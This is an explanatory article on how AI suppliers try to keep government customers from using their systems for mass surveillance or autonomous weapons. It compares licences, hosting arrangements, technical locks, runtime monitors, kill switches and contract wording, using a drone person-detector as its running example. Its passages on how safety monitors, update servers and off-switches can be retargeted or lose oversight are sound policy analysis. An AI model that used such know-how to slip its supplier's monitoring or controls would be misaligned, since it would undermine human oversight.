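# Keeping AI systems out of surveillance and lethal targeting with licences, technical locks and runtime checks

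## The systems, the forbidden uses and the means of control

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems often forbid customers to use them for certain purposes. When the customer is a government, the two main prohibitions are on mass surveillance and on running weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. Here, a use restriction means any such rule, whatever its form, and the supplier is the body that provides the system and sets the rule. A supplier can write a use restriction quickly, but whether it works depends a good deal on whose computers the system runs on and whether anyone can see what the customer does with it.

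The central part of an AI system is the model, a set of numbers (parameters) that training has adjusted until a program using them gives useful answers. A model that spots objects in pictures may have a few million parameters and fit on a drone. The most capable large language models, which answer written requests (prompts), need racks of specialised chips. The supplier can put an enforcement layer around the model, made up of software and staff procedures that monitor, block or record its use.

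The commercial version of Claude, the US company Anthropic's language model, combines three protections, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions more reliably. Safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a usage policy that prohibits specific applications. The policy alone restricts use only by contract, and the safeguards add a layer of enforcement.

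### Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons

Suppliers word their bans on mass surveillance in different and disputed ways, but the bans centre on monitoring large numbers of people who are not individually suspected of anything. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, prohibits deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including monitoring that uses personal data the government has bought (quoted in OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026).

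In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) cite as an example the recent immigration crackdown in Minnesota, where federal agents used AI and other digital tools to track undocumented migrants and protesters. They give no numbers, so whether this counts as "mass" surveillance is debatable. The tracking of protesters is the most significant detail, because attending a protest is not grounds for suspicion.

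States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has one that is precise enough to work with. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, it attacks when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, a point ICRC (2026) stressed again in March.

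Close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, have modes that work this way. Landmines also work this way, though they contain no AI. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. The ICRC also excludes software that helps a person decide, so a program that draws up a list of people to strike falls outside the definition as long as an officer decides on each name, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on it.

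### One detector, three customers

The running example below is an image-recognition service that finds people in drone footage. Its supplier sells it for search and rescue. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of such detectors under disaster conditions, reports that emergency agencies already fly drones in search patterns and run detectors over the video, so that one operator can review ground that a team would need days to walk.

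The detector takes a video frame and returns a list of points, each with a score for how strongly that spot resembles a person. The user sets a threshold, and points that score below it are ignored. A lower threshold finds more people but raises more false alarms. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested YOLO11n, a freely available detector with 2.6 million parameters, on images from mountain searches. They trained the detector and set its threshold at one location to allow one false alarm in every two frames. At 15 locations outside the training data, it found 45% of the people and raised 0.87 false alarms per frame. In low light, all three detector designs tested in *AegisBench* found none of the people.

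Three customers could use the same detector in different ways. A rescue team displays each point on a screen for an operator to check, then sends out walkers. A police unit flies the detector over a demonstration, uses a second program to join the points from successive frames into a path for each person, and uses a third to attach names, perhaps from faces or phone records. A military unit converts the points to ground coordinates and sends them to an armed drone. The detector is a decision aid if an officer examines each point and decides whether to fire. If the drone instead attacks whatever scores above the threshold, the detector and drone together meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the target profile is anything that resembles a person from above.

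The detector works identically in all these cases, turning the same frame into the same points through the same calculations. Converting those points to ground coordinates is also part of ordinary rescue work. In their test flights, Venkat and Anjali counted a detection as correct only if it lay within 25 centimetres of the person's marked position on the ground. Rescue and surveillance researchers also share training images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research on recognising people from the air, lists the public image collections for the task, and most of those that label only humans come from search and rescue.

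If anything, detectors of this kind suit the police better than rescuers, because they find walking people more easily, and injured hikers mostly don't walk as demonstrators do. In Venkat and Anjali's footage from 117 metres up, YOLO11n's 16 best guesses included a walking person in up to 92% of frames, but a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes in at most 7.5%.

The consequences of a mistake do differ from one use to another. Venkat and Anjali recount an earlier study in which a detector with strong benchmark scores, run on video from a real search, marked bushes, rocks and branches as people and missed members of the search team. A rescue operator only has to glance at each false detection, but a weapon with no operator would attack the bush or whoever stood beside it. YOLO11n, as trained here, also has only one category, "person", so it cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

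A supplier who inspects only the frames and the points therefore often cannot tell the permitted use from the forbidden ones. A packed city square is unlikely to be a mountain rescue, but a hillside with three walkers on it could belong to any of the three customers. Whether a use is forbidden depends on its purpose and on what happens to the output. The evidence for both lies outside the detector, in who the customer is, where the drone flies and which program receives the points. Language models are somewhat easier to police, because users often state in the prompt what they want done.

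### Where the model runs

A hosted model runs on computers that the supplier controls, and users reach it over a network. The rescue team uploads its footage and gets points back. Since every frame crosses the supplier's machines, the supplier can log it, reject it or close the account. OpenAI's military contract relies on this arrangement. OpenAI says it offers the Department a cloud service only, runs the safety software itself, keeps the right to update its classifiers (programs that sort requests or outputs into allowed and forbidden), and could terminate the contract over a breach. It does not put its models on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone) because someone might use them there for autonomous lethal weapons.

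A cloud-only contract does not seem to rule out fully autonomous weapons, although OpenAI argues that it does because such weapons would need a model on the device. The ICRC's definition does not depend on where the computation happens, and a weapon with a working radio link could take its targets from a model in a data centre. Hosting the model gives the supplier a chance to notice such a use and cut it off, but this is a weaker assurance than ruling it out.

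An air-gapped network has no connection to outside systems, including the supplier's. According to Shakudo, which sells software for such networks, staff download the model and everything it depends on to a connected machine, verify the files, and carry them to the air-gapped network on approved physical media. The customer then runs the model on its own chips.

Claude reached classified US systems in late 2024 through a platform of the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Scientific American. Whatever the wiring of those systems, the effect for Anthropic is that of an air gap. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no dispute that, once a model is on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts and cannot alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program on the government version does give each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot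 read the scores and the program cannot intervene. The court described the usage policy in that setting as "a purely contractual limit". ("Classified" and "air-gapped" are not the same thing, though. OpenAI's contract also covers classified work, and OpenAI describes that as a hosted service.)

The supplier still has one means of control, the training of new versions. A Claude model does not change after installation, so improving it means replacing it with a newly trained one. A federal appeals court in Washington emphasised this in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the judges it has no remote "kill switch". They answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Department cannot live with systems "trapped in amber". The court's point is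 fair, but this form of control is slow. The Department tests every new version before approving it, and no technical obstacle keeps it from running the old one in the meantime.

An open-weight model, such as YOLO11n, is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Venkat and Anjali retrained YOLO11n on rescue images and ran it on their own video, and a police unit with video of a demonstration could do the same. Its developer, Ultralytics, releases it under AGPL-3.0, a licence that mainly covers sharing source code and lists no forbidden uses. If Ultralytics took the download page offline, existing copies would still work.

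In the remaining form, the supplier ships a device with the model built in. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier research drone that did all its detection on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a bank card, with a small plug-in accelerator. It adjusted its own route, sent only results over the radio, and found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees. Such a drone works without contacting its maker, so the maker has to build any controls into the hardware or software before the sale, for instance a lock that stops the model when its licence runs out.

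| How the model reaches the user | What the supplier can see | What it can block | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | Requests and outputs, unless the contract limits logging | Single requests, single users, whole kinds of use; it can change the filters at any time | The service, at once |
| Installed on an air-gapped network | Nothing, unless the customer hands over records | Only what it trained into the model or packed with it before delivery | Support and future versions; the installed copy keeps running |
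| Downloaded as open weights | Downloads at most | Only what it trained into the model, and users can retrain it | The download page; existing copies keep running |
| Built into a device | Nothing, unless the device reports back | Whatever the locks on the device prevent, for as long as they hold | The model, if the device has to renew a licence or fetch updates; otherwise nothing |

A product can fit more than one row. In the set-up that Venkat and Anjali tested, the detector sends its 16 best image crops from each frame to a larger model on the ground, which scores them again. This raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7%. If the supplier hosted the ground model and cut off a customer who broke the rules, the customer would lose only that gain, because the first detector would still be on the drone.

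### Promises, locks and checks

In a licence or contract, the customer promises to use the system only in permitted ways. The rescue team, for example, agrees to use the service only to look for missing people. A promise can specify a purpose, which no detector can identify, and a supplier can attach one to a model in any of the four forms. However, a promise does not prevent misuse. It gives the supplier grounds to sue, terminate the contract or withhold the next version, but the supplier can act only after learning of the breach.

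A technical lock prevents a forbidden use. The drone service, for example, might show its points only on the supplier's own map screen, so that no other program could use them to steer something. This would restrict the output, which is the source of the danger, but it would also annoy every rescue team that wants the points in its own mapping software. Locks generally obstruct legitimate users in this way, because they respond to features of the request or the set-up and cannot detect the purpose behind it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to get the agency a usable model.

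A check produces evidence. The drone could keep a log that its operator cannot alter, and an auditor could compare the flights with the police list of missing persons. A flight over a city square on a day when nobody was missing would need explaining. Some checks, such as attestation, rely on hardware. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software it is running. Who receives the evidence matters a great deal. The risk scores on the government version of Claude are evidence of a kind, but they stay with the customer, who is the one party with a reason to keep quiet about a breach.

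The same software can serve as both a technical lock and a runtime check. OpenAI, for example, wants its classifiers both to enforce its limits and to let it verify independently that the Department has stayed within them.

Specialists disagree about how far a supplier should go beyond the promise. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group of AI researchers and policy specialists separate unacceptable uses, which people commit, from unacceptable behaviours of the system itself. They write that uses would typically call for penalties after the fact, while behaviours can also call for design requirements beforehand. The drone detector falls under uses, since it is made to find people, and on this view the law would mostly deal with the police unit or the army afterwards. Allison-Hope and Levine argue that companies should go beyond contractual commitments and restrict what their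 products can do. The supplier of a hosted detector can still do this after the sale, but the supplier of an open-weight one has to decide before publishing, when the surest restriction is to withhold the weights.

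## Finding how an AI system or its safety layer could be turned to spying or killing

A supplier that has to choose its restrictions before release first needs a list of possible misuses. A good way to build one is to look at what each part of the system takes in and puts out, and ask who else would want that. This works better than the more obvious method of starting from the product's purpose and imagining it going wrong. For the drone detector, the obvious method would turn up missed hikers and walkers sent to the wrong hillside, but probably not the detector's use to watch a demonstration. The enforcement layer belongs on the list too, because a program that reads every request to catch spies could also be used for surveillance.

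### From research papers to surveillance patents

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues measured how civilian image research contributes to surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers. They also examined a random sample of 100 papers and patents by hand to see what kind of data each one extracts from images. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in the sample extracted data about people. Across the whole collection, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

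The percentages cover more than surveillance, because "data about people" includes the rescue detector and a car that brakes for pedestrians. The fivefold rise is in the raw count, and the conference grew a great deal over those decades. A patent may also describe something its owner never builds. Even so, most of this research is about people, and inventors regularly apply it to surveillance, so a supplier of image software should assume that somebody wants to use its product to watch people until it has a reason to think otherwise.

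A narrower definition still mixes harmless work with the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted papers from 2015 to 2019 on algorithms that could be used to surveil individuals or groups, such as facial recognition, but noted that companies often use the same algorithms for benign tasks like tagging friends in photos. Looking at who did the research does not help much either. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, all mainstream research employers, as the institutions behind the most surveillance-linked work.

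Papers in this field routinely call people "objects", so "object detection" may mean finding pedestrians. 404 Media, which interviewed the researchers about an earlier version of the paper, reports in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this jargon was part of the reason the team read its sample by hand. A supplier drawing up a list of misuses will therefore find little by searching its own documentation for "surveillance". It should look for verbs instead, and ask what the model counts, follows or names.

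### Drawing up the list

Each possible misuse needs an owner, someone who can stop it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, go through the decisions at which a research institution could still halt a military use, such as accepting military funding, choosing a licence or signing a partnership with a defence firm. At most of these points, they argue, nobody has both the authority and the duty to refuse. They illustrate this with a small model in which *n* organisations share responsibility equally and each coordinates with the next with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

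α^(n−1) / n

With the default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. This is only an illustration, because the 0.95 is an assumption, as is the rule that the share becomes 100% once somebody holds a veto. The advice to write a name beside each entry doesn't depend on the model, and following it takes almost no effort.

It also helps to write down who might cause the misuse. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by fourteen security researchers on phone scanning, separate abuse by parties with lawful power over a system, such as governments, from abuse by corrupt staff and hackers, and both of these from abuse by people close to the victim, such as a controlling partner. For a hosted version of the drone service, a first list might look like this:

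| Part of the service | What it sees or controls | Possible misuse | Who might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Where people are | Following demonstrators, aiming a weapon | The customer |
| Log of frames and requests | Footage of everyone the drones passed over | Searching for a person after the event | A government with a court order, supplier staff, a hacker |
| Filter that rejects pictures of crowds | Which frames show a crowd | Raising an alarm whenever people gather | Whoever receives the filter's output |
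| Map of protected sites | Where the hospitals and shelters are | A list of targets | Anyone with a copy |
| Remote off-switch | Whether the drones work | Grounding a rescue service | A government that puts pressure on the supplier, a hacker |

A list that covered only the product would include the detector but none of the others, which the supplier would add to keep the product from doing harm.

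### A monitor that reports on its users

Client-side scanning is the best-studied case of a safety layer that could become a surveillance tool. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that the recipient's device can read it but the company carrying it cannot. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking the content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Governments have promoted it mainly as a way to find images of child sexual abuse.

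In the usual design, a child-protection body that may lawfully hold child sexual abuse images, such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), computes a short fingerprint of each one. This fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, stays nearly the same if someone resizes or re-encodes the picture. The phone's maker ships the list of fingerprints in an ordinary software update, and the phone fingerprints the user's pictures and compares them with the list. If a picture matches, a server will probably run a second automated scan, a human reviewer may look at the picture, and a confirmed match can go to the police. Some versions replace the fingerprints with a trained classifier, which can also catch new images or text.

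Client-side scanning for child abuse images could also be used to search for other material. The phone compares fingerprints without any information on what they depict, and the update that delivers one list can deliver another. "Only policy decisions prevent the scanning expanding" beyond abuse images, Abelson and colleagues write, and they expect governments to change those decisions. They would not be surprised by pressure to add face recognition, because the US clearinghouse for abuse images also looks for missing children. The EU had already named terrorism and organised crime as further targets. For text, Europol uses a list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns. Scanning everyone's phone for those words would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Outsiders would struggle to check what a list covers, because possessing the images behind it is a crime in many countries. Abelson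 and colleagues conclude that client-side scanning is bulk interception, spread over the whole population's devices.

The IWF disagrees. In November 2025 it called the matching of known images effective, already in use and privacy-preserving, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the IWF is describing what a matcher does with its current list, while the security researchers are worried about who will control that list in the future. The main question is whether a promise about scope can hold without a technical barrier to enforce it. Abelson and colleagues had no example of a government retargeting a phone scanner, since Apple had only just proposed the first concrete design.

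In August 2021, Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos against known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, with elaborate cryptography to keep everything else private. Apple paused the plan a month later after public protest. It dropped the plan in December 2022, on the same day that it made end-to-end encryption available for stored photos, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022).

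Apple's fullest explanation is a letter of August 2023 to the Heat Initiative, a child-protection group that had criticised it for dropping automatic photo scanning. In the letter, reprinted in Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, Apple's director of privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". He argued that users could not be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity or religion, and that a system built for one government could bring demands from others. Scanning everyone's stored photos, he added, would also give data thieves new ways in. The letter is hardly neutral, since Apple sells privacy as a feature, but Apple also had good reason to defend its own design and still accepted its critics' main argument.

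Apple kept a related tool, Communication Safety, which also examines pictures on the device. It blurs nude images sent to or from a child's account and offers the child help, and Apple receives none of the content. A detector that informs only its own user gives a government much less to take over, although a later update could make it report to the police, and Abelson and colleagues hold that their analysis applies no matter whom a scanner notifies. Many AI safeguards could also inform only the user. The drone service, for example, could show its operator a warning over a crowd without telling anyone else.

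After more than four years, the EU has still not settled the scope of message scanning. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, would have covered encrypted messages. The member governments' negotiating position of November 2025 no longer contained an explicit duty to scan, according to a news report collected in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). In July 2026 the European Parliament approved the scanning of private chats after first opposing it (n-tv, *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle*, 2026). The resulting interim law lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently do so.

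Talks on a permanent law ended without agreement on 8 December 2026, the seventh round to fail, according to BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal*, writes that the governments wanted to make the scanning of unsuspected people's chats permanent, while the Parliament wanted to limit it to suspects. Breyer campaigns against the law, but a leaked German cable describes the two sides similarly. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and adults grooming children, according to the summary of the cable in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*.

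This history only partly supports the security researchers. On encryption, the scope has shrunk since 2022, and the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but this limit has held so far because people kept defending it. In the last weeks of the talks, the Irish presidency proposed deleting the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could let client-side scanning back in (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

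A monitor on a hosted AI model is easier to retarget than a photo scanner on a phone, because the supplier can change what the monitor looks for without shipping anything an outsider could inspect. The prompts it reads can also reveal more than photos, since people tell language models about their illnesses, marriages and politics.

### A constraint checker inside a weapon

A filter that blocks forbidden actions also has to let permitted ones through, and in a weapon the permitted action is to fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed such a filter with military research funding and called it an "ethical governor". It sits between the program that plans a robot's actions and the weapon itself. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, set out how it works, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

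1. Before the mission, people write down constraints taken from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. A constraint is either a prohibition, which forbids an action, or an obligation, which requires one.
2. During the mission, the planner proposes an attack on the basis of what the sensors report.
3. The governor compares the proposal with every prohibition. If the attack would violate even one, the governor replaces it with the "null response", meaning that the robot does not fire.
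4. If the attack violates no prohibition, the governor looks for an obligation that requires it. If it finds none, the robot again does not fire.
5. If the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the planner, which can look for another plan, and tells the operator which constraint was at stake.

In short, with *F* as the set of prohibitions and *O* as the set of obligations:

attack *a* is permitted ⇔ no *f* in *F* forbids *a*, and at least one *o* in *O* requires *a*

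Suppose the mission has one obligation, to engage armoured vehicles in a certain valley, and one prohibition, on strikes within 200 metres of a hospital. The robot will fire only at an armoured vehicle that is in the valley and more than 200 metres from a hospital. It will not fire at one in the valley that is parked 150 metres from a hospital, or at any vehicle outside the valley, because no obligation covers it. A governor with no obligations loaded never lets the robot fire, which is the right way for it to fail.

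Arkin argues that the governor would reduce unlawful killing. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) proposes an "artificial conscience" for robots that could behave more ethically in battle than humans do. In an interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Arkin also gave practical reasons. Breaches of the laws of war bring war-crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and turn local people hostile, so armies train their troops to obey those laws, and their robots must obey them too. A program also feels no fear or desire for revenge, which is a real advantage over a frightened young soldier.

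The governor applies its rules to labels that other software supplies. If the detector's only category is "person", as with the drone detector, a prohibition on attacking civilians blocks nothing. The governor does not fire unless its orders oblige it to, but it has no similar safeguard against missing information, so a hospital that nobody entered on the map does not stop a strike.

The governor also enforces whatever constraints it holds. Somebody who deletes the hospital rule, or changes "armoured vehicles" to "vehicles", changes what the robot is allowed to attack without touching the rest of it. Arkin's design includes a second component, the responsibility advisor, which prompts the operator to accept responsibility explicitly before the mission and handles overrides. The operator can use an override to stop an attack or to order one that the governor has blocked.

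Another objection is that the governor makes lethal autonomy acceptable, and this applies even if the governor works perfectly. A commander or a parliament that would reject a drone that fires on its own may accept one with a certified governor. If the governor halved the unlawful deaths per strike but the reassurance it gave led to three times as many strikes, unlawful deaths would rise by half. Sahoo and colleagues don't discuss Arkin, but they describe a similar pattern in the ethics reviews of research institutions. They call it laundering because a record of careful deliberation takes the place of a changed decision.

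The objection matters only if armies would not field such weapons without a governor. If they would field them anyway, a weapon with a governor is better than one without. The two sides often talk past each other because they make different forecasts about what armies will do, and neither forecast is easy to test before the weapons exist. A supplier doesn't have to settle the dispute to see that selling a constraint checker to a weapons programme belongs on its list. The checker becomes part of the mechanism that fires the weapon, however it is marketed.

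### A remote off-switch in the wrong hands

A remote off-switch lets a supplier end a forbidden use at once, but anyone else who gains control of the switch can use it to end a permitted one. The chip maker Nvidia made this argument in August 2025, when US lawmakers were considering security controls for exported AI chips and Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected backdoors. In a company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that Nvidia's chips contain kill switches and argued that they never should. He said a switch built into a chip is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would look for. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip that gave the authorities a way in and in which researchers found security flaws. He added that remote wiping on a phone is no precedent, because the phone's owner chooses and controls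 it.

Supporters of chip controls replied that they had not asked for the kill switch Nvidia was attacking. The Chip Security Act, the bill then before Congress, called for a way to verify a chip's location, and a location check cannot turn a chip off. Licences that a chip must renew to keep running are closer to a kill switch, and belong with the other technical locks. Nvidia later developed optional location software, which suggests that it too saw a difference. It also wanted to sell chips in China, where talk of American off-switches was bad for its business.

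Reber's argument is stronger against a secret switch that one party controls than against one that the customer knows about and several parties must operate together. But an ordinary update server gives a supplier much the same power as a purpose-built switch. Abelson and colleagues recount how French and Dutch police took over the update server of Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, and used it to send out a doctored version that made messages easy to intercept. The same method would work on the users of any product that installs its maker's updates without vetting them.

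A government can use an AI system to coerce another country without breaking into the system. If a country's mountain rescue service uses foreign drones, the supplier's home government can order the supplier to cut the service off during a dispute, and the threat alone may be enough to coerce the country. The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model in military use rests on a similar fear. The list should therefore record who can operate each switch, who can give that person orders, and what happens to anyone relying on the system when the switch is used. A drone that loses its licence during a search should at least be able to finish its flight.

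### "No Spy, No Weapon"

A safety layer's own rules can forbid turning it into a weapon or a spying tool. A project called *Ternary Moral Logic* does this with two slogans. "No Spy, No Weapon" bars the use of the framework for surveillance or weapons, and "No Log = No Action" bars any action the system has not recorded. The project describes them as "system-level impossibilities rather than organizational preferences", which would make them much stronger than a licence term. But the framework defines neither "spy" nor "weapon", so it gives no way to decide whether the rescue detector is allowed.

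Several mechanisms are supposed to enforce the rules. Before a high-risk decision, the hardware halts all operations for 500 milliseconds so that nothing happens without authorisation and a log entry. The project calls this pause "Sacred Zero". A control program authorises each action as it is executed, and blockchain records protect the log against tampering. Underneath, a small operating-system core keeps the other programs apart. Engineers can check this core by formal verification, a mathematical proof that code matches its specification.

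None of these mechanisms reveals whether a list of coordinates is going to a rescue team or an armed drone. "No Spy, No Weapon" mentions simulations under adversarial conditions but reports no results from them. It also describes no working system that anyone has tried to put to a forbidden use, so for now the framework is best read as a statement of intent.

The two slogans also conflict. A system that must log every action in a record nobody can erase builds up an account of what its users did, which a spy would want.

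### Limiting what the safety layer can do

The most direct way to protect a log from misuse is to keep less of it. If the drone service deletes its frames after a day, anyone who steals them or obtains them by court order gets at most a day of footage. But deletion also hides slow patterns. If a police unit films one demonstration a week for a month, the images from each flight are gone before anyone can compare the four. The supplier can delete the images but keep the times and places of flights, which preserves most of the pattern and reveals much less about the people filmed, though the list still shows where an agency has been looking.

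Narrow, published rules make it harder to change what a monitor looks for without anyone noticing. If the supplier publishes the rule "flag flights over built-up areas with no open missing-person case", outsiders can object when it becomes "flag flights over mosques". Abelson and colleagues list open design among the basic principles of security engineering, on the old assumption that the enemy already knows the system. Publishing a rule about purpose does little harm, because the customer still needs an open missing-person case, but publishing a classifier is riskier, since people who can examine it can try inputs until one gets through. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the monitor looks for and who receives the alerts, and to keep the model's parameters private. Narrow rules will still miss misuse that their writers did not anticipate.

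Dividing the keys means that no single person can change the rules, open the log or operate the off-switch. Banks do this when they require two officers to approve a large payment. It guards against the failure that Abelson and colleagues consider typical, in which the software works but a trusted insider violates the policy. One of their examples is Edward Snowden, who helped to run the National Security Agency's security systems and took thousands of its secret documents. Dividing the keys also makes a shutdown slower. If a customer starts hunting people with the detector at three in the morning, the supplier has to wake two people to stop it, and a keyholder who refuses can block a justified shutdown as easily as an abusive one. Different organisations should hold the keys, preferably in different countries, because one government can give orders to two employees of the same company.

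An outside auditor can check that the supplier deletes the footage and that the monitor applies only the published rules. If the supplier pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The auditor is also another insider who can see the footage. The supplier can reduce that risk by providing footage of test flights with actors instead of real flights, but then the auditor can check only how the monitor treats actors.

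## Wording a restriction so that a breach can be recognised

A restriction is usable if an outsider, such as an auditor or a judge, can look at what a customer did and decide whether it broke the rule, without asking the supplier what the rule meant. "No surveillance, no killer robots" is very hard to apply, because a police force will call its surveillance crowd safety and an army will say that an officer made the decision to fire.

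Four uses of the drone detector make a reasonable trial for any wording. To keep the customer constant, suppose that a US Army unit is behind all of them:

- It helps a county search for a lost hiker.
- At a city's request, it counts the people at a protest and keeps only the total.
- At the request of the police, it follows one named person, a US citizen, from the protest across the city.
- Abroad, it feeds the detector's output to a program that ranks the people found as targets, and an officer approves each strike.

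### What licences forbid

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues' *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorts 77 behavioural-use clauses (licence terms that forbid named uses) from seven AI licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences have clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some have military clauses. These come in three types, which the paper summarises as forbidding "active deployment of weaponry", "building or optimizing military weapons", and "military surveillance", including related research.

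A detector that aims a gun is clearly part of the active deployment of weaponry. Software that ranks targets is harder to classify, because an officer deploys the weapon and the software only produces a ranking. The ban on building or optimising weapons applies at an earlier stage, and would probably cover a unit that retrains the detector on footage of its own strikes, but not one that uses the detector as delivered.

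The ban on military surveillance depends on who is flying the drone. The Army unit may not follow the protester, but a police department could do it with the same drone and software. The addition about research, by contrast, is too broad. Rescue and surveillance researchers share training images, so a university team that publishes a better hiker detector could be doing research "related to" military surveillance. Even the search for the hiker is arguably covered, since soldiers are watching a hillside from the air.

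Another type in the catalogue is better drafted. It forbids "real time" remote biometric identification (such as recognising people by face or gait) in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. It specifies a technique, a time, a place and a purpose, and most of these leave traces in a system's settings. It is also easy to get around, because software that tracks a protester after an operator clicks on them doesn't use biometrics, and running face recognition on the recording the next morning isn't done in real time.

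None of the 22 summaries mentions a record that would show a breach. McDuff and colleagues are more concerned about the variety of licences. One of the four developers they interviewed said that users struggle to tell licence A from licence B, and another said that licensing was "not our expertise". The researchers propose standard clauses that developers can choose from a menu and adapt to their field. That would reduce the confusion, but standardising a vague clause would not make it clearer.

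### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026 over two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude. OpenAI describes them as "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". Allison-Hope and Levine describe them as mass surveillance of US citizens and the development of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. These wordings cover different cases. A ban on domestic surveillance protects a foreign student in Ohio, but a ban on surveillance of US citizens does not. A ban on development covers a weapon that is still in the laboratory and has never been used. If careful readers paraphrase two short exclusions this differently, a customer and a supplier in a dispute will too.

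The qualifiers matter most. Following one person across a city is not "mass" surveillance, however thoroughly the unit does it. Counting the protesters involves thousands of people but records no names or routes, so it may or may not be "mass" surveillance. A ban on "fully" autonomous targeting does not cover the ranked targets, because an officer approves each one.

### OpenAI's clauses, phrase by phrase

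OpenAI published its contract language in two parts, on 28 February and 2 March 2026. The February text first permits "all lawful purposes" and then makes exceptions.

One of the company's stated "red lines" is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the much narrower contract clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The published text does not define "independently", so it is unclear whether the direction would still count as independent if a second program or a supervising officer were involved. The condition matters more, because it limits the clause to what another rule already forbids.

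The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, may not contain such a rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets out the policy, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say which level is appropriate, and it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. Once the Department has approved such a weapon, it can argue that its policy does not require human control. On that reading, the OpenAI clause forbids nothing unless some law does. The contract also requires rigorous testing for any AI used in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which suggests that it does not rule such uses out.

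The February text also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, but "unconstrained" has no threshold. A programme that tracked every phone in Ohio but deleted the data after 90 days would be constrained by its deletion rule, and it is hard to think of a government programme with no constraints. "Private information" also left a gap because, according to Axios' *Scoop*, it would have excluded location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

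After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon to rework the text. The March addition explicitly covers commercially acquired data, although Axios reported at the time that the two sides had not formally signed it. It bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate" tracking or monitoring.

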